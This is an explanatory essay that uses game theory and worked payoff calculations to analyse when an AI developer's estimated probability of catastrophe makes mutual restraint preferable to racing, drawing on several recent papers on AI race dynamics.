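# When a developer's estimate of AI catastrophe makes mutual restraint better than mutual racing

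## The choice between restraint and racing

An AI race is a competition between developers to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The developers may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or states, above all the United States and China. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do every kind of cognitive work at least as well as competent humans, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far surpass them. Either could bring great wealth, medical breakthroughs and military power, but could also cause a catastrophe, for instance if its developers lost control of it.

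Some developers who fear an AI catastrophe race anyway. The usual explanation is that stopping alone would only give someone else the lead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model this situation in two ways. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, so a promise to hold back needs penalties to enforce it. In an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma), each developer would hold back if it were sure the others would, so the main problem is finding a way to be sure.

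Both forms assume that each developer prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. This is far from obvious for a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, because that leaves a 75 to 90 percent chance that the race ends without catastrophe and someone wins a large prize.

### Four payoffs and three games

Take two developers with two choices each. Racing means developing advanced AI as fast as one can, and restraint means holding development back. A payoff is a number for how much a developer values a result. Where the result depends on luck, the payoff is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Every developer then has four payoffs, with letters taken from the standard names in game theory:

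- R ("reward"): both developers restrain.
- T ("temptation"): it races while the other restrains.
- S ("sucker's payoff"): it restrains while the other races.
- P ("punishment"): both race.

The order of these four numbers determines which game the developers are in. Two comparisons matter most. The preference condition, R > P, means that the developer would rather all restrain than all race. The assurance condition, R ≥ T, means that the developer would restrain if it were sure the other would.

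| Game | Order of payoffs | Preference condition | Assurance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | fails | fails |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | holds | fails |
| Assurance game | R ≥ T > P > S | holds | holds |

In both deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, each developer races whatever it expects the other to do. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome an enforceable treaty that stopped them both, but developers in deadlock would reject it. The preference condition is necessary for an assurance game but not sufficient, since it also holds in the prisoner's dilemma. The assurance condition is stricter, because T exceeds P in every row and a developer who ranks R at or above T must therefore also rank R above P.

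Much of the debate about racing concerns S, the outcome for a developer that holds back alone, but neither condition depends on S. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival. Such an official ranks P above S, as do the players in all three games. The commentator Hunter Ash points out that a developer cannot retaliate once its rival's AI is running, and concludes that mutual restraint fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes him and replies that however bad losing is, it does not turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. That is right, although a very low S does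 make a developer need more certainty that its rival will restrain before it does so itself.

Deadlock gets less attention, but it occurs in a simple game meant to imitate an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs for a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two players who both develop unsafely earn twice as much as two who are both careful. The order of R and P can flip when we count the risk that unsafe players build up over the whole race. Two careful players expect 59 points each. Two unsafe players expect 68 each, reduced by their chance of losing everything, so a player would prefer mutual restraint only if they estimated that chance at more than about 13 percent.

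A prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when R rises above T. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this change in stages. They start with the payoffs they attribute to advocates of racing, which are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They lower P, the payoff from joint racing, to 1 because of the dangers of a race, which include preventive war and takeover by an AI with the wrong goals. T still exceeds R, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower T to 3 because they doubt that the first to build AGI would dominate everyone else. Finally, they raise R to 5 to account for the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, which makes the game an assurance game.

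They ask readers to consider only the order of these numbers, and they derive none of them from a probability. They also look too cautious in letting the danger of catastrophe lower P but not T, because a developer that loses control of its AI while racing alone suffers too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accounts for this by giving a lone racer and a joint race the same chance of catastrophe. As that chance rises, T falls while R stays the same, and past some point the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. That point depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is.

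### The assurance argument in *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build ASI would be an assurance game. They grant two premises to advocates of an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project: that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that these premises make the race extremely dangerous in three ways.

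The first danger of racing is war. A nuclear power that expects a rival's ASI to make its deterrent useless has reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip plants before the project is finished. It might hold off if it could steal the research and keep pace, but then the leader would have no secure lead. A project of this size is very hard to hide, so the leader is unlikely to avoid either problem through secrecy.

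The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely it is, but they argue that it becomes more likely and more harmful if AI can give a decisive advantage. A system able to overwhelm great powers could overwhelm its maker. An advantage that large implies a very fast jump in capability, which leaves little time to develop new methods of control when the old ones stop working. A race also pulls researchers and money away from that work.

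The last danger remains even if the winner keeps control of the ASI. Whoever commanded it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, and democratic checks would be too weak to restrain them.

To truly win the race, a state would have to avoid all three risks, and joint restraint avoids them. Katzke and Futerman therefore give joint restraint a payoff of 10 and joint racing a payoff of 1. Their text gives the lone racer 2 and the lone abstainer 0, though their printed table, read in the usual order, reverses these two payoffs. With the payoffs in the text, a state does better to restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is above one in nine. This is why they think a treaty could work even if verification were far from perfect.

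The 10 and the 1 are illustrations, though, and the preference behind them is asserted. They write that both states would prefer not to develop ASI given "a non-negligible probability" of war, loss of control or political upheaval, but they give no figure and don't weigh the gains against the danger. Their premise about survival explains why they see no need to. Suppose a state cares only about survival, which it values at 1. It gets 1 under joint restraint and 1 minus the chance of ruin in a joint race, whether the ruin comes from war, loss of control or the rival's victory. R then exceeds P whenever the chance of ruin is above zero, so no estimate of that chance is needed.

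They next infer from the same premise that a state will not develop ASI if it believes its rival won't. Preferring mutual restraint to mutual racing does not imply this, since players in a prisoner's dilemma have that preference and race anyway. But a state that wants only to survive, and has nothing to fear from its rival, would take on the risks of an ASI project for no benefit. Both this step and the previous one need a new argument for a player who wants more than survival.

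### When the player is a company

A company is such a player. It wants revenue, market position or the fulfilment of a mission, and it may lose these to a competitor without being at anyone's mercy. This makes restraint less frightening, because S is less terrible, but it also makes racing more attractive. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that winning is exactly as good as losing is bad, so a race without catastrophe is worth nothing on average and any risk of catastrophe puts P below R. The author concedes in a footnote that deadlock appears at low risk once losing is less bad than winning is good. That plausibly describes companies, since second place in a growing market can still pay well.

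The three dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* also change when the racer is a company. War would strike the company's country and perhaps its data centres, but most of the harm would fall on others. Concentration of power could even be a reason for the company to race. Katzke and Futerman name a single company among the possible holders of an overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country, and its leaders would count that as a loss only if they valued democracy for its own sake. Loss of control is the danger that applies best to a company, because it would harm the company's leaders along with everybody else.

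It matters whether one models that harm as shared. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company whose gamble on unsafe development fails loses its earnings and its prize, while its rival's payoff is unaffected. This describes a firm ruined by a scandal or lawsuit reasonably well, but it describes human extinction poorly, because the company that held back would lose as much as the one that raced.

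There are also more companies near the frontier than rival superpowers. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states and expect additional players to shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational. Companies do have one advantage over great powers, because a government can change the payoffs of every firm under its law at once.

None of this shows that a company must prefer to race. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly", and this would be true for companies as well as states if the technology were dangerous enough. How dangerous it would have to be is a quantitative question.

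### A halt or a delay

"Restraint" can mean a halt or a delay. Under a halt, nobody ever builds the technology, and R is the value of a world without it. Under a delay, somebody builds it later, hopefully more safely, and R includes the prize at that later date. A developer who expects advanced AI to cure diseases and multiply wealth would lose those benefits under a halt but only postpone them under a delay. That developer can therefore meet the preference condition for a pause of some years but not for a permanent ban.

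Writers on the race do not always distinguish a halt from a delay. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* models restraint as a halt, in which neither side builds, nothing happens, and both get zero. Katzke and Futerman refer in one place to not developing ASI and in another to "slow and cooperative development". Public proposals also vary. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The prohibition would be a delay if both conditions were eventually met, and a halt otherwise.

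Roussel and colleagues treat restraint as a delay. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. If both pause, one of them still wins, with the same odds as in a joint race. Joint restraint therefore removes the risk without reducing the prize, so R exceeds P however mild the catastrophe, and deadlock cannot arise. The assurance condition can still fail, because a state that races against a pausing rival improves its odds of winning. For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest decided mostly by skill, their formulas give a prisoner's dilemma as long as catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, with total defeat as the zero point. From there to about 8.9 times, the game is an assurance game, and beyond that each state pauses whatever the other does. An actual pause would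 postpone benefits and leave some risk in place, so the preference condition would no longer hold automatically.

### The meaning of a catastrophe estimate

A developer's catastrophe estimate, q, is the probability it assigns to catastrophe if the developers race. The estimate is a subjective degree of belief, because there is no record of past transitions to superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency, and two informed people can differ widely. A developer's preference depends on its own estimate, even if that estimate is mistaken. Definitions of catastrophe also differ. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include any event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, whereas others include only extinction or permanent loss of control.

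The estimate also depends on an assumed course of events. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of an ASI if it built one. If it does not build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, with results it considers just as bad, so it builds. Each figure assumes a different American decision, and the 20 percent mostly reflects a belief about China. Convincing evidence that China would hold back could bring the 20 percent close to zero and reverse the decision without changing the 10 percent.

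An overall forecast of AI catastrophe is therefore not an estimate of q. Suppose someone puts the overall chance at 15 percent, believes there is a 30 percent chance that developers will hold back, and thinks the danger in that case would be 2 percent. To be consistent, this person must put the danger of a race at about 21 percent. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 percent for a racing state from surveys about the transition to advanced AI in general, so it may well be too low for a race.

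## The break-even probability of catastrophe

Whether a developer prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing depends on q and on the values it assigns to a safe victory (W), a rival's safe victory (L) and catastrophe (D). A 15 percent risk may be worth taking for one prize and not for another. Given those values, there is a break-even probability of catastrophe, below which the developer prefers mutual racing and above which it prefers mutual restraint. The calculation is simplest when restraint means a permanent halt.

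### A model with a permanent halt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a model of this kind. A halt is worth 0 to both developers, so the other payoffs measure gains and losses against a world without superintelligence. If only one developer tries to build it, that developer is certain to succeed, and catastrophe follows with probability q. If both try, each has an even chance of being first. The probability of catastrophe is still q, because the paper assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or stop it from appearing, so only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe.

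Catastrophe costs both developers the same amount, D, which is negative. |D| is the size of that loss without the minus sign. The four payoffs are then:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − q|D|
- P = (1 − q)m − q|D|
- S = (1 − q)L − q|D|

The average prize m is halfway between W and L because the developer has an even chance of winning. T, P and S all include the same catastrophe at the same probability, and differ only in what the developer gets if no catastrophe occurs. It gets W if it races alone (T), m if both race (P), and L if it holds back while the other races (S).

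The preference condition, R > P, now means that joint racing has a negative expected payoff. This happens when the expected loss, q|D|, is larger than the expected gain, (1 − q)m. Solving for q gives the preference threshold:

q > m / (m + |D|)

For the assurance condition, R ≥ T, the developer compares a halt with racing alone. It would be certain to win that race, so W takes the place of m:

q ≥ W / (W + |D|)

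Winning is better than losing, so W is larger than m, which makes the assurance threshold higher than the preference threshold. A developer whose estimate is below both thresholds is in a deadlock. A developer whose estimate is between them is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one whose estimate is above both is in an assurance game.

The post works out only the assurance threshold, because m is 0 in the basic model and the preference threshold is then 0 too. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the assurance threshold is 50 percent, roughly the figure that Hunter Ash thinks a treaty would need. The threshold falls to 10 percent if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post describes 9 as a conservative ratio, since catastrophe would mean a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. Whether a given developer would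 agree depends on what it values.

### How bad catastrophe has to be

For a developer that already has an estimate of q, it is more useful to calculate how large |D| must be. The preference condition holds when |D| is more than (1 − q)/q times m. When q is 10 percent, a safe ending is nine times as likely as catastrophe, so catastrophe must be more than nine times as bad as the average prize is good. The same multiples apply to the assurance condition, with W in place of m.

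| Catastrophe estimate | Preference condition: loss must exceed | The same, if losing the race is worth 0 | Assurance condition: loss must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 × m | 4.5 × W | 9 × W |
| 15% | 5.7 × m | 2.8 × W | 5.7 × W |
| 20% | 4 × m | 2 × W | 4 × W |
| 25% | 3 × m | 1.5 × W | 3 × W |

A developer who thinks catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as the average prize is good will prefer a halt at any probability of catastrophe from 10 to 25 percent. One who thinks it is less than three times as bad will prefer the race throughout that range. The estimate matters only to developers whose ratio is between three and nine, who will prefer the race at 10 percent and a halt at 25 percent.

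The gap between the two thresholds depends on L. If losing is worth nearly as much as winning, m is close to W and the thresholds almost meet, so a prisoner's dilemma arises only in a narrow range. If losing is worth 0, the range is wide. With a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, for example, it includes every developer for whom catastrophe is between 2.8 and 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

### One set of values, three games

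Suppose a developer values winning at 10, a rival's safe victory at 2 and catastrophe at −40. The average prize is 6, so the preference threshold is 6/46, or 13 percent. The assurance threshold is 10/50, or 20 percent.

| q | T | R | P | S | Order | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 0 | 1.4 | −2.2 | T > P > R > S | Deadlock |
| 15% | 2.5 | 0 | −0.9 | −4.3 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
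| 25% | −2.5 | 0 | −5.5 | −8.5 | R > T > P > S | Assurance game |

To take one cell, P at 15 percent is 0.85 × 6 minus 0.15 × 40, which is 5.1 minus 6, or −0.9.

This developer has the same values in every row, but it would reject a binding treaty at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, sign one and look for ways to cheat at 15 percent, and comply at 25 percent as long as it trusted the other side. Developers with the same values could therefore disagree about a treaty just because their estimates differ by a few percentage points.

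In this model, the more a developer dreads a rival's victory, the more attractive a joint halt becomes, because that dread lowers what the developer can expect from a joint race. People often cite the same dread as a reason to reject a joint halt. Suppose the developer values a rival's victory, L, at −10 instead of 2. The average prize drops to 0, and at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe P becomes −4, which is worse than a joint halt. T is still 5, so the deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Changing L cannot produce an assurance game, because neither R nor T depends on it.

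According to the post, a developer who is favoured to win can also be in deadlock while its rival is not. With the values in the table, a developer with a 75 percent chance of winning has an expected prize of 8 from a safe race and a preference threshold of 17 percent. Its rival, with a 25 percent chance, has an expected prize of 4 and a threshold of 9 percent. If both put the risk at 15 percent, the rival would welcome a permanent ban but the favoured developer would refuse it. The assurance threshold is 20 percent for both, because a lone racer is sure to win.

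### Why the size of the catastrophe doesn't stop a lone developer

The thresholds so far concern joint restraint. A developer that expects its rival to race whatever happens faces a different choice, between P and S. Subtracting one from the other gives:

P − S = (1 − q)(m − L) = (1 − q)(W − L)/2

If the rival races, the developer faces the same risk q and the same loss from catastrophe whether or not it joins in, so catastrophe drops out of the comparison. Joining changes only its chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. In the example, the advantage of joining is 3.6 at an estimate of 10 percent and 3.0 at 25 percent. Both figures would be the same if catastrophe were worth −4,000 instead of −40. As long as the developer would rather win than lose and q is below 100 percent, it does better by racing when its rival races.

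Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, illustrates this with two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles are enough to burn it down. A tenant living there alone would never light any, but one whose neighbour already lights them might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in this situation, since the tenants would naturally start with the candles unlit. His best explanation is that both got used to lighting small, harmless candles and kept lighting candles when only large ones were on sale. He suspects that AI developers may be in a similar position, where everyone expects everyone else to push ahead because doing so used to be much less dangerous.

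The size of the catastrophe still matters to a developer that is unsure what its rival will do. Suppose it thinks the rival will restrain with probability p. Restraint is then the better choice when p is greater than:

(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

In the example with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the developer must be 3 / (3 + 2.5), or 55 percent, sure that its rival will show restraint. The catastrophe cancels from P − S but not from R − T, because a developer that races against a restrained rival creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. If catastrophe is worth −100 instead of −40, R − T rises to 17.5, and the developer needs to be only 15 percent sure. A greater fear of losing raises the threshold, which is 75 percent when L is −10 and catastrophe is −40.

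### The "suicide region"

The same cancelling appears in a model with a quite different basis, the theory of real options, which Tan (2026) uses in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The theory treats an irreversible investment as something a firm can make now or put off until it knows more, and it normally predicts delay when a mistake would be very costly. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost and takes the prize if the system is safe, while the other pays nothing and gets little or nothing. A catastrophe harms both equally.

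Tan compares the payoff of leading with the payoff of following. Expected catastrophe appears in both and cancels, so a player deploys as soon as the prize covers the investment cost, adjusted for the chance that the system is safe. With an investment cost of 1, a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and nothing for the follower, the prize only has to exceed 1.2. But deployment doesn't have a positive expected payoff until the prize also covers the expected catastrophe. If the catastrophe costs 40, that takes a prize of 8.2. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Within it, rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Doubling the catastrophe to 80 leaves the lower limit at 1.2 and raises the upper one to 15.3. A worse catastrophe thus makes the region larger without holding anybody back. (Tan's proof subtracts the two limits in the wrong order, but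 the conclusion stands.)

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power that refrains from a first strike avoids catastrophe as long as its adversary also refrains, so the threat of catastrophe is a reason only against striking. The prize needed to justify a strike therefore rises with the destruction it would cause. Tan concludes that deterrence fails for AGI because waiting offers no protection.

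This conclusion assumes that somebody will deploy. Tan's players choose between leading and following, and in both cases one of them deploys. He says his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is a given. He distinguishes it from a RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, who model an earlier stage at which both sides can still choose whether to race. They find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

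The two findings are compatible because they concern different pairs of payoffs. In Tan's argument, the catastrophe term cancels when the rival races, a result the LessWrong post's model reproduces in P − S. The RAND result concerns R and T, the payoffs when the rival holds back, and there the term remains. Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike compares an attack with a peace in which nobody attacks, so it is the assurance condition with an investment cost added. His contrast between nuclear weapons and AGI therefore depends on whether the rival can be expected to hold back.

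Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements would work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good objection in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game an agreement only has to make each developer confident enough that the other will pause.

Tan's own remedies do change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys an uncertified system, which adds a cost that the follower doesn't share. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to remove the region entirely, and concedes that nobody could post that much. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example above, winner and loser get 12 between them, so a treaty that split this equally would give each 6 from any safe race. P and S would then be equal, and a developer would gain nothing by joining a race. T would also fall, which would lower the assurance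 threshold from 20 to 13 percent, while the preference threshold would stay at 13. Sharing would therefore remove the prisoner's dilemma, but it wouldn't persuade a developer that puts the risk at 10 percent to prefer mutual restraint, because its average prize would be the same as before.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety rather than making an all-or-nothing choice. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but they still race above that size, where achieving AGI has a negative expected value. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

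### When a second racer adds danger

The risk of catastrophe cancels out only if a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Conitzer tests this assumption with a simple game. Each player decides whether to set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors. Doing so gives that player a benefit of 1 but causes each player an expected loss of x.

Conitzer first assumes that the losses add up, so that two racers cause a loss of 2x. When x is 1/4, both players prefer joint racing to joint restraint. When it is 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 3/2, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does, because a racer loses more than it gains by racing. No value of x makes this version an assurance game. He then assumes that the losses don't add up, as when self-improving AI either always ends humanity or never does. With x at 3/2, this version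 is an assurance game, and these payoffs cannot produce a prisoner's dilemma.

He suspects the truth is somewhere in between. If a second racer adds half as much danger as the first, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma when x is between 2/3 and 1, and in an assurance game when x is between 1 and 2. Above 2, each restrains even if the other races. The more danger a second racer adds, the smaller the catastrophe needed to deter a developer acting alone.

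A similar change to the LessWrong post's model has a large effect. In a comment below the post, its author accepts that a loser's misaligned system might also cause a catastrophe, and that restraint could then be the only stable outcome over a range of high estimates. Take the developer who values winning at 10, a rival's victory at 2 and catastrophe at −40. Suppose a single project carries a 15 percent risk and two projects fail independently, so a joint race carries a risk of about 28 percent. P falls to −6.8 while S stays at −4.3, so the developer does better to stay out if its rival races. But T is still 2.5, so it does better to race if its rival stays out. This is the game of chicken, in which each wants the other to give way. The same result holds without full independence, as long as a second racer raises the risk from 15 percent to more than about 22 percent.

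A developer may put the probability of catastrophe from a joint race at 25 percent but think a lone project with time to spare would be much safer. It would then prefer joint restraint to joint racing but still break a treaty to build alone. We therefore need the developer's estimate for a lone race to know whether the assurance condition holds. Separately, estimates can differ because each developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's.

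The danger can also fall on one developer alone. In the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, only the winner can suffer a setback, and if it does, it loses its own earnings. Against an opponent that is always careful, a player that always chooses unsafe development expects 121.6 points before accounting for the chance of a setback, while a careful player expects 59. Restraint is therefore the best reply to restraint once the maximum risk reaches 51.5 percent. A careful player facing an unsafe one expects only 5.4 points but has no risk of a setback, so restraint becomes the better reply to unsafe development once the maximum risk reaches 92.1 percent. This second threshold would not exist if the loss fell on both players alike.

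The experiment gives some evidence on whether people act on thresholds like these. The analysis covered 338 participants, who played with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. At 10 percent, joint unsafe play is the only stable outcome if each player must pick one way of playing and stick to it. At 60 and 90 percent, joint safety is also stable. Participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 56 percent of the time at both of the others. The difference between 60 and 90 percent was not significant, as expected when both risks have the same two stable outcomes. The opponent's previous move predicted unsafe play much better than the level of risk did. The stakes were small sums of money, so the results are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a risk of extinction, but they suggest that crossing a threshold may not be enough to change behaviour.

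In the repeated game, unconditional safety is never stable, even at 90 percent, because a player who chooses the unsafe option once and the safe one afterwards finishes half a step ahead of an always-safe opponent and wins with almost no risk. A model with only two options, racing or restraint, leaves out such small violations. If one violation is enough to win, the relevant q is the danger of that violation, which may be far below the danger of an all-out race.

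### A pause that gives up nothing

Everything so far has set R at 0 because a halt gives up the prize. R is larger in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where one of two pausing states still wins. A safe win there is worth 1, a safe loss 1 minus the winner's advantage, and catastrophe −C. Let m again be the average of a safe win and a safe loss for two equally capable states. If both pause, each expects m. If both race, with the 15 percent risk, each expects 0.85m − 0.15C. The difference is:

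R − P = 0.15 × (m + C)

This is positive for any prize and any catastrophe. It would also be positive at any other level of danger, because the 15 percent is only a multiplier.

The remaining two thresholds bound the assurance game. Above the "cooperation" threshold for C, a state's best reply is to pause if its rival pauses. Above the "unilateral break" threshold, its best reply is to pause even if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues call the interval between the two thresholds Trust.

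The thresholds depend on how much the extra speed from racing helps a state whose rival pauses, which in turn depends on a parameter for technological uncertainty. When that parameter is 0.1 and the states are equal, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. With a winner-take-all prize, the lone racer's expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.5 for a joint pause. These payoffs are equal when C is about 1.6.

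When its rival races, a state has an 18 percent chance of winning if it pauses and a 50 percent chance if it races too. But pausing also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12.3 percent, because the pausing state's system is safe if it wins. This reduction is worth more as C grows, and it outweighs the lower chance of winning once C exceeds about 8.9. C doesn't cancel out of the comparison in this model because a state that restrains itself can still win. In the LessWrong post's model such a state never wins, so it can't lower the danger by holding back alone.

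A lead has opposite effects on a state's willingness to stop in the two models. Suppose one state's lead gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the leader then pauses whatever the laggard does once C is above 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches 3.6. They call the outcome where the leader pauses and the laggard races Subversion. The leader is more willing to pause than the laggard because a pause protects its lead. Under a permanent halt, the leader is less willing to stop because it would give up a larger expected prize.

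They also use the 15 percent both as the risk from racing and to set how much speed a racer gains by skipping precautions. A higher figure therefore makes joint pausing stable at a lower C, but it makes pausing alone worthwhile only at a higher C, because the more reckless rival is also faster. At a 10 percent risk, joint pausing would be stable from a C of about 2.2, and pausing alone would be worthwhile from 6.7. At 25 percent, those thresholds would be about 0.8 and 15.8. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent as a middle figure. They report median forecasts of human extinction of around 5 percent, and a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 percent put at least a 10 percent chance on catastrophes of this magnitude.

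Their values of C are measured from total defeat, while the multiples for a permanent halt are measured from a world without superintelligence, so the two are not directly comparable. If a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 on their scale, halfway between total defeat and victory, then a joint halt is worth as much as a joint pause, and the assurance condition holds when C is at least 2.3. This threshold is a little above their 1.6 because a lone racer under a halt is certain to win.

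A joint pause and a permanent halt lead to different games when even the loser would be better off with superintelligence than without it. One of their cases has a safe loss worth 0.3. Suppose the world without superintelligence is worth 0.2 and C is 1.5. Under a joint pause, each state expects 0.65, and a state that races alone expects 0.57, so they are in an assurance game. Under a permanent halt, each state gets 0.2, while a joint race is worth 0.33 and racing alone 0.63, so they are in deadlock. The danger, the prize and the catastrophe are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the states expect to get superintelligence after holding back.

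In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven that presents their model to general readers, Roussel and colleagues caution that the threshold may not have been crossed. They point to current investment and competitive rhetoric as signs that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. But in their model, for any C between 1.6 and 8.9, two equal states that expect each other to race will race, even though both would prefer to pause together. Heavy investment could reflect either this situation or a low estimate of the costs, so the race alone doesn't show that the states prefer it to a joint pause.

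## How much success and catastrophe are worth to the developer

A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent prefers a race to a permanent halt if catastrophe is less than three times as bad as the average prize is good, and prefers a halt if it is more than nine times as bad. This ratio can be far below three for a developer who counts only the years they have left to live, and far above nine for one who counts only material wealth.

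### A person who counts only their own life

Advanced AI might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Someone who wants above all to stay alive could then gain enormously from it, while a catastrophe would take away only the few decades they had left. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) builds a simple go/no-go model on this idea, in which the world either launches superintelligence immediately or never does.

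Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average living person has 40 years left. This is roughly global life expectancy at birth, 73 years, minus the median age, a little over 30. He assumes that with safe superintelligence, new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Someone who faced that risk every year could expect to live another 1,400 years or so. He considers this conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

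The launch kills everyone at once with probability x. It raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below about 97 percent. The average person loses 40 years of life in a catastrophe and gains 1,360 from success, so the loss is about one thirty-fourth of the gain.

A person with these values would accept the risks considered here for far fewer than 1,400 years of life. A 25 percent chance of death is worth taking if success extends their remaining life from 40 years to more than 53, and a 10 percent chance is worth taking if success extends it to more than 44. Even a 1 percent chance that safe superintelligence delivers the full 1,400 years would justify a 25 percent risk.

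Bostrom told a reader that his model shows only that, given its assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97 percent. He added that the model ignores diminishing returns and who benefits. He does not call a 97 percent risk acceptable, and he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

Bostrom also models one choice for everyone alive, with no rival developers. If the cures would reach everybody no matter who builds the superintelligence, a rival's safe victory is worth as much as one's own (L = W), and T, P and S are all equal. A developer who wants only a longer life would then reject a permanent halt but have no reason to race, unless a second racer brought the cures sooner. To explain a race, we need a prize that goes to the winner. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want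 to speed up AI, but leaves them out of his calculations.

### Discounting and diminishing returns to a longer life

The 97 percent treats a year of life in the thirtieth century as equal to next year. Most people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate r. For someone with a constant yearly chance of death h, the years ahead are worth 1/(h + r) undiscounted years. At 3 percent, the middle rate that Bostrom uses in his models of when to launch, 40 more years are worth about 18 and 1,400 more years only about 33. His formulas then give these break-even risks for someone with 40 years left:

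| Life expectancy after a safe launch | No discounting | Discounting at 3 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 20% | 9% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 100 years | 60% | 27% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |

A selfish developer who discounts at 3 percent therefore prefers the race at any estimated risk of catastrophe from 10 to 25 percent if they expect a successful launch to give them more than about 89 years. If they expect fewer than 51 years, they prefer a halt at any risk in that range. Between those figures, their choice depends on their estimate of the risk.

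Age also makes a large difference. At a 3 percent discount rate, and with a life expectancy of 1,400 years if AI succeeds, someone with 10 years left to live breaks even at a 76 percent chance of catastrophe, and someone with 60 years left at 34 percent. Bostrom argues that the old, sick and poor have less to lose, so they should generally want an earlier launch than the comfortable and secure.

A better life would also justify more risk. If life after a safe launch were twice as good, the acceptable risk of 44 percent in the table would rise to 72 percent. But people may be less willing than this to trade years for quality. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. At one month per year, excellent health without extra years would justify at most about an 8 percent risk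 of death.

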